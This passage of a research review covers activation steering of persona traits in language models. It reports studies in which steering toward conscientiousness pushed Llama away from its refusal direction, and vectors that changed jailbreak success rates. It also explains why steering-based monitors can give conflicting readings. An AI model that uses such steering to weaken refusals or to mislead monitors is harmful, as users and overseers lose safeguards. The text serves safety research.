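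Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-4B. When they trained it to explain its answers like an expert, its expertise score on a general exam rose from 26.3 to 64.3, and its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. An ordinary reward for expertise raised the expertise score only to 30.6. On mathematics, the expertise score reached 46.1, not far above the 43.1 from imitating a stronger model. VSPO also helped the model resist misleading statements from the user, raising its accuracy in those cases from 23.6% to 64.2%.

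The behaviour part of the reward depends only on how strongly the program steered, and nothing checks whether the answer shows the behaviour. With a poor vector, the model would therefore learn the wrong habit, and the researchers call this dependence on the vector the method's main limitation. They also tested only styles of answering questions, not characters in conversation. For Oskar, r₀ would have to measure how good a reply is, not whether an answer is correct.

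### Prompted and steered personas differ in safety

A developer who has tested a character as a prompt cannot assume that a steered version is equally safe. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personality profiles by prompting and by steering, then asked them harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers far more often when steered, whereas Gemma and Qwen models did so more often when prompted. On Llama, a highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted and the most harmful when steered.

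The researchers explain this reversal by the geometry of the model's activations. Earlier research had found a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the refusal direction, so steering towards conscientiousness also steers the model away from refusal. The reversal persisted under much weaker steering, so overly strong steering is not its only cause.

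Preventative steering can have similar side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that general knowledge scores hardly changed as they increased the strength of the vector, but refusals did. With a vector against making things up, the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still made things up in most of its answers. The training data had weakened refusal, so the vector may mainly have undone that damage. With a vector against flattery, successful attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test, while unsafe answers fell slightly on another. These are single runs, and the small differences may be noise. The results are still a reason to test refusals separately, since a score for general ability would not have shown either change.

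### Different vectors with the same effect

It is tempting to treat a vector that makes Oskar drier as the model's own representation of dryness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the success of steering can't establish this. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the output is approximately J × v, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that J × v₀ = 0, then

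J × (v + v₀) = J × v

and v + v₀ steers exactly as well as v. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two activations. The vectors (2, 1) and (3, 0) both raise the sum by 3, so no test of the output can tell which one is the real dryness vector.

The algebra is sound, but J changes with the prompt and with every token. A direction that has no effect on one reply may affect the next, so fewer vectors may be interchangeable over a whole conversation than over a single token. In experiments on two small models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 made almost no difference. This is weak evidence if v is much longer than 1, because the added vector would then be relatively small. In another comparison, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions but had similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that many vectors are equivalent,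 but the effects would also be similar if neither vector did very much.

Steering can be useful even if the vector is not unique, but monitoring is more sensitive to the choice of vector. In the example with two activations, a reply with activations (0, 3) has a projection of 1.34 on the first vector and 0 on the second. A program could report that Oskar has kept some of his dryness or lost it, depending on which of these two equally good steering vectors it used. A developer should check a monitor's readings against judgements of the replies themselves before relying on it.

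### Evidence from open models

All these experiments used open models, because outside researchers can't read or change the activations of a model that is available only through a company's interface. The three models in the Assistant Axis study had between 27 and 70 billion weights. None was among the most capable of its time, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. The lack of reasoning may matter, because when Zeng and colleagues added a vector for malice to gpt-oss-20b, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was moving towards harmful content, and then changed course. A reasoning model might correct a drifting persona in the same way, or its reasoning might lead it to drop a character that a vector was maintaining.
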